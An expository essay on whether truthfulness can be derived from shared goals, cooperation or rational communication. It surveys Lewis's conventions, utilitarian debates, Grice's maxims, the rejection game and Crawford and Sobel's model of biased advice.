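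Lewis later made it a convention of truthfulness and trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful in a language means uttering a sentence only if one believes what it means in that language. Being trusting means believing what one hears in it. A convention exists when people generally do both, expect each other to, and have a reason to conform because of that expectation. They must also prefer that everyone conform rather than all but one, another language must have been able to serve the same purpose, and all of this must be common knowledge. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether Lewis had a good reason to add trust. It adds little in the bus game, because Ben will trust Ann anyway if he expects the truth and wants the right bus.

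Lewis requires that another language could have done the job, and the inverted code is one such language. Suppose the people of some town had always said "4" when the 7 was the right bus, and everyone had always understood them. On Lewis's account, "4" would mean the 7 in their language, and they would be truthful in it. Ann lies by using the inverted code only if an established practice already gives her words their ordinary meaning. So when people with a shared goal succeed in communicating, there is some language in which they are telling the truth. Their goal doesn't determine which language that is, or whether they succeed.

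Amadae (2018), in *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics*, illustrates the approach with a lookout who signals whether there are one or two attackers. He and his comrade both do well if they understand the signal the same way, and badly otherwise. For Lewis and the game theorists who followed him, Amadae writes, truthfulness comes from aligned interests, and deception from mixed motives. She contrasts this with the view of John Searle and Paul Grice that communication itself presupposes a commitment to truth; Grice's maxims for conversation include one of truthfulness. Lewis's theory gives the owner of the bad car no reason to be honest, and she can exploit the convention.

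### Could reason alone pick the truthful code?

Lewis relied on knowledge of an existing practice. Ann and Ben might seem able to do without it if the truthful code were slightly better than its rivals. Inverting every answer takes some effort, so perhaps the truthful code is worth 1 and the inverted code only 0.9.

Hodgson himself had found a game, now called Hi-Lo, in which this kind of advantage is not enough. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, presents it as a problem for two footballers. One can pass left or right, and the other must simultaneously run left or right to meet the ball. If both go right they have an 11% chance of scoring, if both go left they have a 10% chance, and otherwise they have none. Passing right is the better choice only if the probability that the other player runs right is more than 10/21, or about 48%, even though right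 looks obvious. The other player faces the same problem. Sugden imagines a coach telling both of them to go right. The first player replies that this is good advice for him only if his teammate follows it, and that the coach has given his teammate no more reason to follow it than he has given the first player.

*Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) argues that act-utilitarians cannot solve this problem even by thinking for longer, using a method called dynamic deliberation. An agent using this method starts with provisional probabilities, shifts them towards whatever looks better, and calculates again. In the bus game, the result depends on where the probabilities start. If *t* and *b* both start at 0.6, the method leads to the truthful code. If they start at 0.4, it leads to the inverted code, and if they start at exactly 0.5, it leads to neither.

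A more radical solution is for the footballers to stop asking "What should I do, given what I expect the other to do?" and ask "What should we do?" The answer would be to go right, and each could then do his part. Sugden calls this team reasoning and regards Hodgson as one of its founders. Hayward, in *Doing Our "Best"?*, argues that utilitarians should accept both individual reasons and team reasons as fundamental, because altruists who follow only individual reasons often do worse. Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, is similar. Each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does her part in the best plan for that group.

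If team reasoning is part of rationality, shared goals do lead to the truthful code whenever it is the best one. When it ties with the inverted code, even a team needs something to break the tie. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people are good at breaking such ties. Sugden retells an example of David Gauthier's, set in 1910, in which one person has arranged to meet another off the 12:05 train from Leicester to London. Too late, they realize that two trains arrive at that time, at different stations. They don't mind which station they meet at. Both know that one of the railways carries more passengers, so its station stands out, and they can both go there. The ordinary meanings of words stand out in much the same way. Schelling thought it rational to use any such clue that both parties will notice. Standard game theory leaves these clues out because they don't affect the payoffs.

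### Singer and the value of the practice

Peter Singer, in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), looked for a utilitarian reason to tell the truth. He suggested, among other things, that there is only one way to be right and many ways to be wrong. Suppose Ann could name any of four buses, and there is an even chance that Ben will believe her. If she names the right bus, he reaches the hospital at least half the time. If she names a wrong one, he gets there only when he disbelieves her and then happens to pick the right bus from the other three, which is about 17% of the time.

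MIT OpenCourseWare objects that some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings. Singer thought one could always rephrase such a question to allow more, but the extra answers may make no practical difference. For example, "there is a late train and the moon is made of cheese" would not mislead anyone in a way that mattered to his journey. The example of the four buses also has a problem. If Ben ignores Ann and picks a bus at random, he will take the one she names 25% of the time, and a true answer will then do no better than a false one. Giving Ben an even chance of believing Ann therefore already assumes that he leans towards trusting her, which Hodgson said he had no reason to do.

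Singer's best-known reply is that truth-telling is a useful practice, so a utilitarian has a reason to tell the truth in order to support it. Hodgson had anticipated this. He granted that utilitarians might have good reason to develop a habit of truthfulness, but said that forming it would mean resolving not to apply their principle to each act, and so partly giving the principle up. The handout compares this to loving one's children. A utilitarian may do well to be a loving parent, even though she will then sometimes favour her own children when a stranger needs her help more. The handout adds that a single lie does a practice very little harm, so Singer's reason will often be weak.

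That leaves room for white lies, though Singer found it hard to imagine a perfect utilitarian having any reason to tell one. Suppose Ben has bought a hat and asks Ann whether it suits him. He can't return it, so nothing he does depends on her answer, but the more confident he is that he looks good, the happier he will be. If he believes whatever she says, a utilitarian Ann will always say yes. The guarantee of an honest equilibrium does not apply here, because the payoff depends directly on what Ben believes. Yet if everyone knows how utilitarians answer this question, lying does not raise average happiness. Say that half of all hats suit their owners, and that an owner's happiness equals his confidence, from 0 to 1, that he looks good. With honest answers, half the owners are at 1 and half at 0, for an average of 0.5. If every owner hears "yes" and knows that utilitarians always say it,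 they are all at 0.5.

### Starting by luck

Allan Gibbard wrote his Harvard dissertation on utilitarianism and coordination in 1971, and he lists its publication as a book in 1990. Much of it concerns two utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis, each of whom should go to the courts only if the other will. On Piper's reading, Gibbard sometimes suggests that both might turn up by luck, which would give each a reason to expect the other next time. Lewis gave chance a similar role in the origin of conventions.

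In the bus game, one lucky answer can be enough to give Ann a reason to tell the truth. Suppose Ben thinks it 98% likely that Ann's answers are random, 1% likely that she always names the right bus and 1% likely that she always names the wrong one. The first time he asks, he has no reason to believe or disbelieve her. If her answer turns out to be right, the probability that she always names the right bus doubles to 2%, and the probability that her next answer will be right rises to 51%, so taking the bus she names becomes his better choice. If Ann knows this, she has a clear reason to tell him the truth. Had her first answer been wrong, the same reasoning would have led them to the inverted code.

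J. L. Mackie also used simple games in *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that act-utilitarianism leaves room for cooperation and "allows an approximation to truth-telling". He conceded that promises would have only a limited role in a utilitarian society, but thought this no great loss, since their normal function is to help people with divergent purposes reach a compromise. Another version of Hodgson's argument concerns a single act-utilitarian among people who are not utilitarians but know that he is. Sumner (1969), in *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, a review of Hodgson's book, explains that this person's own principle, correctly applied, would supposedly prevent him from doing as much good as he might. Mackie replied that such a person's efforts need not be self-defeating.

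### Piper's objection

Piper, who had discussed utilitarianism and publicity in the 1978 paper, rejects these replies. In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she argues that Gibbard and Lewis assume what Hodgson asked them to show. She grants that if both tennis players know the same precedents and give them the same weight, each can predict what the other will do. But there can be a precedent for keeping agreements only if people have already been able to make and keep them. To refute Hodgson, she says, one would have to show that utilitarians could establish these practices by utilitarian reasoning alone. She makes a similar charge against Singer.

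Piper also denies that the players face a choice between two options. She writes that without any basis for expectations, people who have "agreed" to play tennis might equally well walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand. If both turned up at the courts, they would have no reason to see this as the solution to a problem. By the same argument, Ben has no reason to single out "always right" and "always wrong" from the countless ways in which Ann's noises might be related to buses.

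Piper considers the suggestion, which she credits to John Rawls, that people might remember truthfulness from before they all became utilitarians. She answers that a rule of thumb was useful then partly because the non-utilitarian majority followed it, and that everyone in the new society knows this reason no longer holds. They must therefore suspend their old expectations until they have worked out which acts are best, but they need expectations to work that out.

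This may be true of some rules, but it is less convincing for truthfulness. Before her conversion, Ann had a good utilitarian reason to name the right bus, which was that Ben would take it. Their conversions remove this reason only if Ann and Ben expect them to. Neither wants communication to break down, and neither has acquired a motive to mislead the other, so it isn't clear why they should disregard the evidence of a lifetime's conversations.

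Regan found the same weakness in Hodgson's argument about punishment. Hodgson imagined a ruler, whom Regan calls Rex, who is known to be an act-utilitarian and will punish a crime only if this deters later ones. According to Hodgson, punishing one criminal cannot deter the next, because potential criminals predict what Rex will do from his principle, not his record. Regan replied that this assumes nothing Rex does can change what people expect. Rex would be right not to punish if expectations were fixed, since punishment would be pointless, but if they can change, Hodgson has given no reason why Rex cannot change them. Regan admitted that he had not proved that act-utilitarians can influence expectations, and only asked why they could not, given that other people do.

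For truth-telling, the fixed expectation would be Ben's certainty that Ann's answers are random, which no run of correct answers could change. But neither that certainty nor trust follows from her being a rational utilitarian. At exactly even odds, every answer is equally good by her standards, so she could name the right bus every time and still be rational.

Piper is right that nobody has derived truthfulness from utilitarian reasoning alone, and the bus game shows that nobody can, because random talk satisfies all of Hodgson's premises and contains no reliable truth-telling. But the truthful code satisfies the same premises, so Hodgson was wrong to conclude that people who satisfy them are bound to lose the benefits of communication. Regan reached the same verdict in 1980, writing that act-utilitarianism does not guarantee truth-telling or promising, and that Hodgson's mistake was to think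 it makes them impossible.

Many sensible practices would also fail Piper's demand. No one can derive driving on the right from a wish to avoid collisions, yet a driver in France who wants to avoid them should keep right. Ann is in the same position if she lives in a town where people usually believe what they hear about buses. Her principle did not create that trust, but while it exists, naming the wrong bus would send Ben away from the hospital, against her own goal.

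## Conversation: whether Grice's rule of truthfulness follows from cooperation

Ann's wish to help Ben gave her a reason to tell the truth only because people in her town already did so. Many linguists and philosophers have hoped to derive truthfulness from helpfulness more directly, using Paul Grice's theory of conversation. In lectures in 1967, Grice proposed that people who talk to each other follow a Cooperative Principle, under which each speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point.

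He placed four groups of maxims under this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), be clear (Manner), and try to make their contributions true (Quality). Quality contains two narrower rules: "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." The first rule forbids lying. Stokke, in *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*, quotes Grice's suggestion that the other maxims operate only if people assume that speakers obey this rule.

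The maxims explain how people communicate more than they literally say. If Mary says that some of the cookies were eaten, her listener will conclude that some are left, although her sentence would be true even if they were all gone. He reasons that if she had known they were all gone, Quantity would have required her to say so. *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game*, an undated manuscript, calls it a widespread intuition that the maxims follow from cooperation and rationality. If that is right, any rational person who cooperates in a conversation will be honest, at least by the standard that forbids only lying.

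### Cooperating without telling the truth

Giorgio Sbardolini argued in *Is Honesty Rational?* (2022) that the maxim of Quality does not follow from cooperation. Structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions, does not require honest speech any more than dishonest speech, even when combined with the Cooperative Principle.

One difficulty is that the principle refers only to the accepted purpose of the conversation, whatever that is. Grice stated his maxims for conversations that aim at "a maximally effective exchange of information". Two friends trading tall stories have another aim, and a false story may serve it better than a true one. Even when the aim is to exchange information, a falsehood can achieve it. Suppose Ann and Ben agree in advance that she will name the wrong bus, so that an eavesdropper cannot follow him. She says something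 she believes is false, given the ordinary meaning of her words, but she is still cooperating with Ben.

Stokke gives an example that doesn't involve a private code. Louise asks Thelma whether she is OK to drive, and Thelma replies that she hasn't been drinking. Louise knows this is false, but Thelma doesn't realize that Louise knows. Louise still takes Thelma to mean that she is OK to drive, because she assumes that Thelma's answer is relevant. Stokke concludes that listeners can presume that a speaker is being cooperative even when they know she is being untruthful.

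Thelma is cooperative only in a weak sense, since she keeps to the subject while trying to mislead her friend about it. In *Strategic Conversation* (2013), Asher and Lascarides use a stricter notion and prove that Gricean cooperation in their model is equivalent to the participants having aligned preferences. Thelma would not count as cooperative in that sense. But Hodgson's utilitarians also had aligned preferences, and these were compatible with talking at random.

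The manuscript on Gricean equilibria goes further by giving games in which speaker and listener have identical payoffs but no equilibrium satisfies both Quality and Quantity. Suppose Mary's confidence that all the cookies were eaten is 0%, 90% or 100%, each equally likely. She can say only "some" or "all", and the listener then guesses how confident she is. Both lose the square of the difference between his guess and her actual confidence. The manuscript interprets Quality as requiring certainty, so if Mary obeys both maxims, she says "all" at 100% and "some" otherwise. When the listener hears "some", his best guess is 45%, the average of 0% and 90%. But then, when Mary is 90% confident, she does better to say "all", because he guesses 100% and is off by only 10 points instead of 45.

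Mary has broken the rule about adequate evidence, but she hasn't lied, because she thinks the cookies are probably all gone. She also wouldn't need to overstate if she could say "probably all". In the bus game, a shared goal guaranteed an honest equilibrium provided that the speaker had a message for every state, but Mary has only two messages for three states.

Another response is to define honesty so that it follows from cooperation. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honesty in speech consists in following the whole Cooperative Principle. They retell a story in which persecutors rowed up to Saint Athanasius on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. He said only what he believed, but gave them less information than they needed, so by this definition he was dishonest. The definition makes it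 trivial that cooperative speakers are honest, but it doesn't explain why a rational person should cooperate, particularly with persecutors.

### Credibility

Sbardolini's own proposal does not assume cooperation. It starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1978 theory of assertion. People in a conversation share a common ground, the stock of things they jointly take for granted. To assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, and it is added unless somebody rejects it. Sbardolini argues that although there is no single most rational way to behave in such a conversation, Quality follows from its structure if the participants are sensitive to credibility. On this account, honesty rests on an expectation of reciprocity, and cooperation results from rational communication.

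Joseph Farrell had already given credibility a central place in game theory with *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. His players share a language, so even an unexpected message has a clear literal meaning, and only its credibility limits what they can communicate. If a shop's sign advertises its lowest prices "today" every day of the year, customers understand the sign but none believe it. A shopkeeper who wants them to believe it during a real sale therefore has a reason to take it down afterwards.

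How good this reason is depends on what customers can find out, because she only needs to seem credible. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) describes how uncooperative speakers can appear to follow the maxims in order to win trust or escape damaging commitments. Reciprocity does not always help either. Le Quement and Patel (2018), in *Communication as Gift-Exchange*, analysed cheap talk between people who like to repay kindness with kindness, and found that strong reciprocity often makes full and efficient communication impossible. A key reason is that telling the truth is not in itself kind. The owner of a good car who truthfully calls it good is helping herself make a sale, and the buyer owes her nothing for it. Sbardolini's expectation of reciprocity need not be a taste for repaying favours, but any version of it needs an explanation of what the listener is supposed to be returning.

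### The rejection game

Incurvati and Sbardolini's *The rejection game* (2023) turned Stalnaker's picture into a game. The speaker sees which of two states holds, for example whether Franz is in Amsterdam, and asserts one or the other. The listener, who can't see the state, accepts or rejects what she says.

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker asserts the truth | Speaker *a* + λ*b*, listener *b* | Both 0 |
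| Speaker asserts a falsehood | Speaker *a*, listener 0 | Speaker 0, listener *b* |

Here *a* is what the speaker gains when the listener accepts what she says, and *b* is what the listener gains by accepting a truth or rejecting a falsehood. Both are positive. The speaker's sympathy, λ, is the share of the listener's gain that she also enjoys when he accepts something true, and it can be zero.

In what Incurvati and Sbardolini call the quality equilibrium, the speaker always tells the truth and the listener always accepts. In another equilibrium, the community of liars, she always lies and he always rejects. He has no reason to accept lies, and while he rejects everything, she gets nothing whatever she says. In Lewis's signalling games, people who always asserted the opposite of the facts would just be speaking a different language. But in the rejection game, the listener cannot respond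 to "Franz is in Amsterdam" by concluding that Franz is elsewhere, so her lies are useless to him even if she always lies. The payoffs understate this loss, because he gets *b* both for rejecting a lie and for accepting a truth, although only the truth adds anything to the common ground.

Unlike the speaker so far, a car salesman cares which of his assertions the listener accepts. Suppose he has no sympathy for his customer, and earns 1 by selling a car as bad, at a low price, and 1 + *x* by selling it as good. He may then call every car good. In Incurvati and Sbardolini's "noise" equilibrium, the customer ignores what he says and accepts with a frequency equal to the share of good cars. With the payoffs in the table, however, the customer would usually do better by changing strategy. If 60% of cars are good, accepting 60% of the claims at random makes the customer right 52% of the time,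 while accepting all of them makes him right 60% of the time. The true equilibrium is the one from the original car sale, in which the customer always buys.

If good cars are scarcer, there is a semi-truthful equilibrium. The customer always believes the salesman when he calls a car bad, but believes him only with probability 1/(1 + *x*) when he calls one good, so the more the salesman stands to gain from lying, the less often "good" is believed. Suppose *x* is 1 and four cars in ten are good. The salesman calls all four good, along with four of the six bad ones. "Good" is then right half the time, so the customer is willing to believe it half the time. With a bad car, the salesman can get a payoff of 1 for certain by admitting it is bad, or an even chance of 2 by lying, so he has no reason to change either.

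Over ten cars the salesman earns 10 on average, and the customer judges correctly six times. If the salesman were truthful and the customer trusted him, the salesman would earn 14 and the customer would be right every time. But as in the original car sale, if the customer trusted him, the salesman would do better to lie about the bad cars.

### Why the power to reject is not enough

The threat of rejection does not give a speaker a reason to be honest if she cares only about being accepted (λ = 0). The listener does not know where Franz is, so he can decide only how often to accept each sentence, and "Franz is in Amsterdam" has the same chance of acceptance whether it is true or false. The speaker will therefore choose whichever sentence he accepts more often, regardless of where Franz is. If he accepts both equally often, she has no preference between truth and falsehood. Even in the quality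 equilibrium, she tells the truth only because lying would be no better for her.

Any sympathy for the listener breaks this tie. If the listener accepts everything, the truth is worth *a* + λ*b* to the speaker and a lie is worth *a*. Incurvati and Sbardolini leave the case of a sympathetic salesman to later work, but adding his bonus, *x*, to their payoffs gives a rough idea of what to expect. When the customer is trusting and the car is bad, he gets 1 + λ*b* from telling the truth and 1 + *x* from lying, so he is honest only if λ*b* is at least *x*. If *b* is 1 and λ is 0.1, he will lie for any bonus above 0.1.

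Sympathy does not rule out the community of liars either. When the listener rejects everything, the speaker gets nothing whether she lies or tells the truth, however much she cares about him. But this equilibrium is fragile, because she loses nothing by starting to tell the truth, and once more than half of her assertions are true, he does better to accept them.

### What the simulations found

To explain how people might arrive at the quality equilibrium, Incurvati and Sbardolini make four assumptions:

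1. Listeners prefer to reject untruths.
2. Speakers prefer to avoid rejection.
3. Their interests overlap at least partly.
4. They learn from experience.

They then simulated players who know nothing about each other's preferences and learn by trial and error. Each option starts with the same stock of reward, and a player chooses an option with a probability equal to its share of the total. Each round adds the player's earnings to the chosen option's stock and removes a little from the stock of an option picked at random, to represent limited memory. All states were equally likely, *a* and *b* were both 1, and the speaker did not care which state the listener accepted. Each simulation ran until the chance of a true and accepted assertion passed 99.9%, or for 100,000 rounds. The main experiment had 500 runs.

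With two states, a speaker who picks a strategy at random has a 25% chance of picking complete truthfulness. When the listener could reject but the speaker had no sympathy, the figure was 22%. When the speaker had sympathy but the listener had to accept everything, it was 27.6%. With both sympathy and the possibility of rejection, it was close to 100%. Incurvati and Sbardolini suggest that a speaker who is never rejected settles into her first habits because everything she says is rewarded, and that rejection unsettles those habits long enough for her to discover that the truth is rewarded more.

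Further runs, 100 for each number of states, showed how far this success extends.

| Number of states | Fully truthful by chance | Fully truthful after learning | Assertions the listener accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | over 99% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 3.7% | over 99% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 95% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 34% | 79.9% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 5% | 47.6% |

With five states there are 3,125 strategies to search, and the speaker often fails to find the truthful one in time. The listener still accepts four assertions in five, which seems more trust than the speaker deserves. Incurvati and Sbardolini point out that a speaker can earn trust by being truthful in some states and then exploit it in others, but they don't know whether the effect is robust or comes from the limits of their model. They also replaced sympathy with random mistakes, a rule of changing course after a rejection, and combinations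 of the two. None of these produced complete truthfulness more than 19% of the time, though all made the community of liars unlikely.

Incurvati and Sbardolini conclude, on mixed evidence, that a marginal amount of sympathy is enough. They prove that the quality equilibrium is evolutionarily stable for any λ above zero, meaning roughly that a population already in it will resist a small number of deviants. But in every simulation for which they report λ, it is 1, which is a good deal more than marginal because it makes an accepted truth worth twice as much to the speaker as an accepted lie.

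### Loose talk

A different objection is that there is no rule of truthfulness to explain. Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, argue that people expect each other's words to be relevant, not literally true. Words are relevant, roughly, if they are likely to yield knowledge worth the effort of understanding them. For example, someone planning a cycling holiday says that Holland is flat. Holland has hills, but her companion correctly concludes that the cycling will be easy, and never thinks of concluding that there are no hills.

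How much looseness people accept depends on what the listener will do, which counts against the reply that they simply expect approximate truth. If a lecture "starts at five", students won't mind if it starts at five past, but they will if it starts at five to. If it "ends at seven", they would rather it ended early. Wilson and Sperber also cite experiments in which strangers asked people for the time. People tended to round their answers to the nearest five minutes when they thought more accuracy wouldn't be useful. Even people with digital watches did this, though rounding took them extra effort.

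Incurvati and Sbardolini reply that abandoning Quality would mean abandoning Grice's whole account of conversation, which they consider a significant loss. They agree that people often say untrue things, and their game has equilibria in which speakers deceive. But they think truthfulness is still the default, because when we discover a lie we ask why the person told it, but we don't ask why people tell the truth. They take Quality to be a generalization, with exceptions, about how people typically talk given certain incentives.

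This answer works reasonably well for liars, but Wilson and Sperber had already granted that Grice could give a reasonable account of lies. Their case rests on remarks like the one about Holland, where nobody is deceiving anyone. The rejection game could accommodate such remarks, because Incurvati and Sbardolini begin with listeners who reject "inappropriate" speech, and treat that as untruthful speech only for simplicity. If listeners instead reject whatever would lead them to false conclusions they care about, the cyclist's companion will accept that Holland is flat. But the rule that emerges would then forbid misleading people, which is different from Grice's rule about what speakers say.

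### Preferences, sympathy and learning

The preference for rejecting untruths comes closest to one that every rational listener has, since accurate beliefs help with most goals, but there are exceptions, such as Ben when he asked about his hat. Speakers do not always want listeners to accept what they say. A general might leak his real plan hoping that the enemy will dismiss it as a trick. Sympathy depends on what the speaker happens to want, and a swindler with no sympathy (λ = 0) still has consistent preferences.

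The players in the simulations learn from experience, as rationality seems to require, but they learn in a way that no rational agent who knew the payoffs would. When the listener has to accept everything and λ is 1, a speaker gets 2 for each truth and 1 for each lie. A rational speaker would always tell the truth, while the simulated one learned to do so only 27.6% of the time. If the listener can reject, rational players who expect only lies and rejections have no reason to change. Incurvati and Sbardolini say that their conclusions hold all the more for rational agents because they hold for unsophisticated ones, but this does not follow. When rational speakers know the payoffs and have some sympathy, the community of liars is possible only because listeners can reject what they say.

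The assumption of sympathy has some support as a claim about human beings. Incurvati and Sbardolini cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Most proposers offer roughly 40% or half, although a selfish responder should accept even a cent. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little. But the explanations that fitted best were a preference for being honest and for being seen as honest, and neither is sympathy. In the rejection game, sympathy (λ) gives a speaker no reason to avoid a falsehood that doesn't harm her listener, whereas a speaker who dislikes lying has a reason to avoid that too. Her honesty would come from a goal she already had, whether or not her listener could reject what she said.

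## Advice from a biased expert

The car seller wanted a sale whatever the car was like, while Ann wanted exactly what was best for Ben. Most advisers fall somewhere in between. A financial adviser whose fee grows with the amount her client puts into shares may want him to invest a little more than he should, but she doesn't want him to lose everything. Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk has very different effects when interests coincide and when they conflict. Wolitzky (2024) writes in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that thinking about the cases in between led Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to what is now the standard model of biased advice, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

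In its simplest version, the adviser knows the share *s* of savings, between 0 and 1, that her client ought to invest. Before she speaks, he thinks all values of *s* equally likely. She sends him a message, which is cheap talk, and he invests a share *a*. His loss is (*a* − *s*)², so he wants to match *s* exactly. Her loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)², so she wants him to invest *b* more than he should. Both know her bias, *b*. If *b* is 0.05 and he should invest 40%, she would like him to invest 45%, but she would much rather see him invest 40% than 70%. Because losses are squared, the client does best to invest the expected value of *s* given her message.

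### Why she cannot reveal everything

Suppose there were a revealing equilibrium. The client could work out *s* from every message, and would invest exactly that share. An adviser who sees that *s* is 0.40 would then lose 0.05², or 0.0025, by sending the message for 0.40. If she sent the message for 0.45 instead, he would invest 45% and she would lose nothing. She gains by switching, so this can't be an equilibrium. The same argument works for any positive bias, however small.

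The proof holds whatever the messages say, so it rules out plain figures, inverted figures and any code the two might invent. They might agree, for example, that she always adds five points and he always subtracts five. But if he subtracts five from whatever she says, she will add ten. If he learns to subtract ten, she will add fifteen, and so on until they run out of numbers. The job applicants who all added ten points to their exam marks would have the same problem, so something else, such as a cost of lying, must have stopped them from adding twenty.

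The proof depends on the adviser being able to exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky explains that if the receiver has a single best action in each state, a revealing equilibrium exists exactly when the sender never prefers the action the receiver would take in a different state. Suppose the right share can only be 0, 25%, 50% or 75%. An adviser with a bias of five points can now exaggerate only by 25 points or more, which would take her client at least 20 points past the investment she wants. The truth leaves him only five points short of it, so she tells the truth. She gains from exaggerating only when her bias exceeds 12.5 points. In Wolitzky's example the bias is 18.75 points, so an adviser who sees that the right share is 0 would claim it is 25%, missing her target by 6.25 points instead of 18.75.

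### What she can still tell him

When *s* can take any value, some information can still get through. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals *s* lies in. To see why, take any two investments that she can bring about by what she says. At some value *t* of *s*, she likes both equally. She prefers the smaller investment when *s* is below *t* and the larger when *s* is above it, which divides the possible values into intervals.

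The number of intervals is limited. When *s* is at the borderline *t* between two intervals, the expert wants an investment of *t* + *b*, which is halfway between the two she can get. The client makes the smaller investment only when *s* is no higher than *t*, so that investment is no higher than *t*. It is therefore at least *b* below what she wants, and the larger one is at least *b* above. Any two investments must be at least 2*b* apart, so only a finite number can fit between 0 and 1.

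The same condition determines the boundaries. Suppose the interval just below *t* has length *L* and the one just above has length *M*. The client invests the midpoint of whichever interval she names, which is *t* − *L*/2 or *t* + *M*/2. For *t* + *b* to be halfway between them, *b* + *L*/2 must equal *M*/2 − *b*, so *M* = *L* + 4*b*, and each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*₁, their total length is *NL*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This must equal 1, and *L*₁ must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

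When *b* is 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so an equilibrium can have at most three. In the three-interval equilibrium, the lengths are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. At the upper boundary, the adviser would like an investment of 51.7%. The messages for the intervals on either side lead to investments of 30% and 73.3%. Both are 21.7 percentage points from the one she wants, so she has no preference between them. The table gives all the equilibria, with full disclosure for comparison.

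| What the adviser reveals | Boundaries | Client invests | Client's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 50% | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| One of two intervals | 40% | 20% or 70% | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| One of three intervals | 13.3%, 46.7% | 6.7%, 30% or 73.3% | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Everything (not an equilibrium) | – | *s* | 0 | 0.0025 |

The intervals are wider higher up the range because the adviser is tempted to exaggerate. If they tried to split the range into equal halves, the client would invest 25% or 75%. An adviser who saw 48% would want 53%, which is closer to 75%, so she would claim that *s* was in the upper half. Moving the boundary down to 40% lowers the investments to 20% and 70% and removes the temptation. An adviser who sees 38% wants 43%, which is closer to 20% than to 70%.

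A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. With a bias of 1 point there can be up to seven intervals, and with 12 points at most two. At 25 points or more, the adviser can tell him nothing useful.

The equilibrium in the first row, which economists call babbling, works like the one in the bus game where Ann answered at random and Ben ignored her, and it exists whatever the size of the bias. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium instead. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which rules out any equilibrium where an adviser who sees that *s* is 0 would want to prove it if she could. Her client would have good reason to believe such a confession, since her bias is upwards. If she confesses, he invests nothing, but she wants him to invest 5%. With three intervals he invests 6.7%, which is closer to what she wants, so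 she doesn't wish to confess. With two intervals he invests 20%, and with babbling he invests 50%, so in both cases she would rather confess. Only the equilibrium with three intervals remains.

Crawford and Sobel also state in their theorem that if *N* intervals are possible, so is any smaller number. This follows directly from the formula when all values of *s* are equally likely, but the general case is harder to prove. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, used a counterexample to show that the original proof, which had been in print for almost forty years, contained false statements. They also gave a correct proof of the theorem.

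In every row of the table, the adviser's average loss exceeds the client's by *b*², which is 0.0025. They therefore agree about which equilibrium is best, and both would prefer full disclosure to any of them. If the adviser could commit, before seeing the figure, to reporting it exactly, she would cut her own average loss from 0.0184 to 0.0025. She can't do this with cheap talk, because once she has seen the figure she would gain by exaggerating, and her client knows it.

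### Whether the vague adviser is dishonest

An adviser who says "you should invest somewhere between 13% and 47%" may know that the right figure is 22%. Her statement is true, so she isn't lying. She isn't deceiving her client by Sobel's test either, because every other message in use would have convinced him that 22% was impossible. She fails only the standard that requires her to volunteer what she knows. Crawford and Sobel's theorem therefore rules out full disclosure but doesn't force anyone to lie, because an adviser who is allowed to be vague can carry out each of the equilibria in the table using only true statements.

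A lie would sometimes help the client more than the truth. If the right figure is 15%, the true statement "between 13% and 47%" leads him to invest 30%, which is 15 points too much. If the expert falsely told him "below 13%", he would invest 6.7%, which is about eight points too little. She tells the truth because she wants him to invest 20%, and 30% is closer to that than 6.7% is.

If she had to enter an exact figure on a form, as the car seller had to enter "good" or "bad", she could not always be truthful. If she were, her entries would reveal everything she knew, and she would want to exaggerate. She might instead enter 30% whenever the truth lay between 13% and 47%. Nearly all her entries would then be false, but a client who knew her habits would learn as much from them as from the true but vague statement.

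These two advisers are the same in the model, because words there have no meaning beyond how the players use them. Dean (2017), in another set of lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, points out that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, study a version of the model in which some messages go astray. They say that messages there get their meaning only from the sender's equilibrium strategy, so it is hard to make sense of honesty. To say whether the adviser is lying, we have to bring in the accepted meanings of English words from outside the model. This is reasonable, since her client speaks English, but we can't then learn from any theorem about the model which of the two advisers we will meet.

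Blume and colleagues also found that errors in transmission can help. In an example they take from Roger Myerson, a sender can communicate only by carrier pigeon, and half of all pigeons get lost. She releases a pigeon in one of two states and not in the other. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state, and if it doesn't, he can't tell whether she sent one. Both do better this way than they could with reliable messages, because the remaining doubt removes her motive to mislead him. In Crawford and Sobel's model with squared losses, a little noise can make both parties better off at almost every level of bias.

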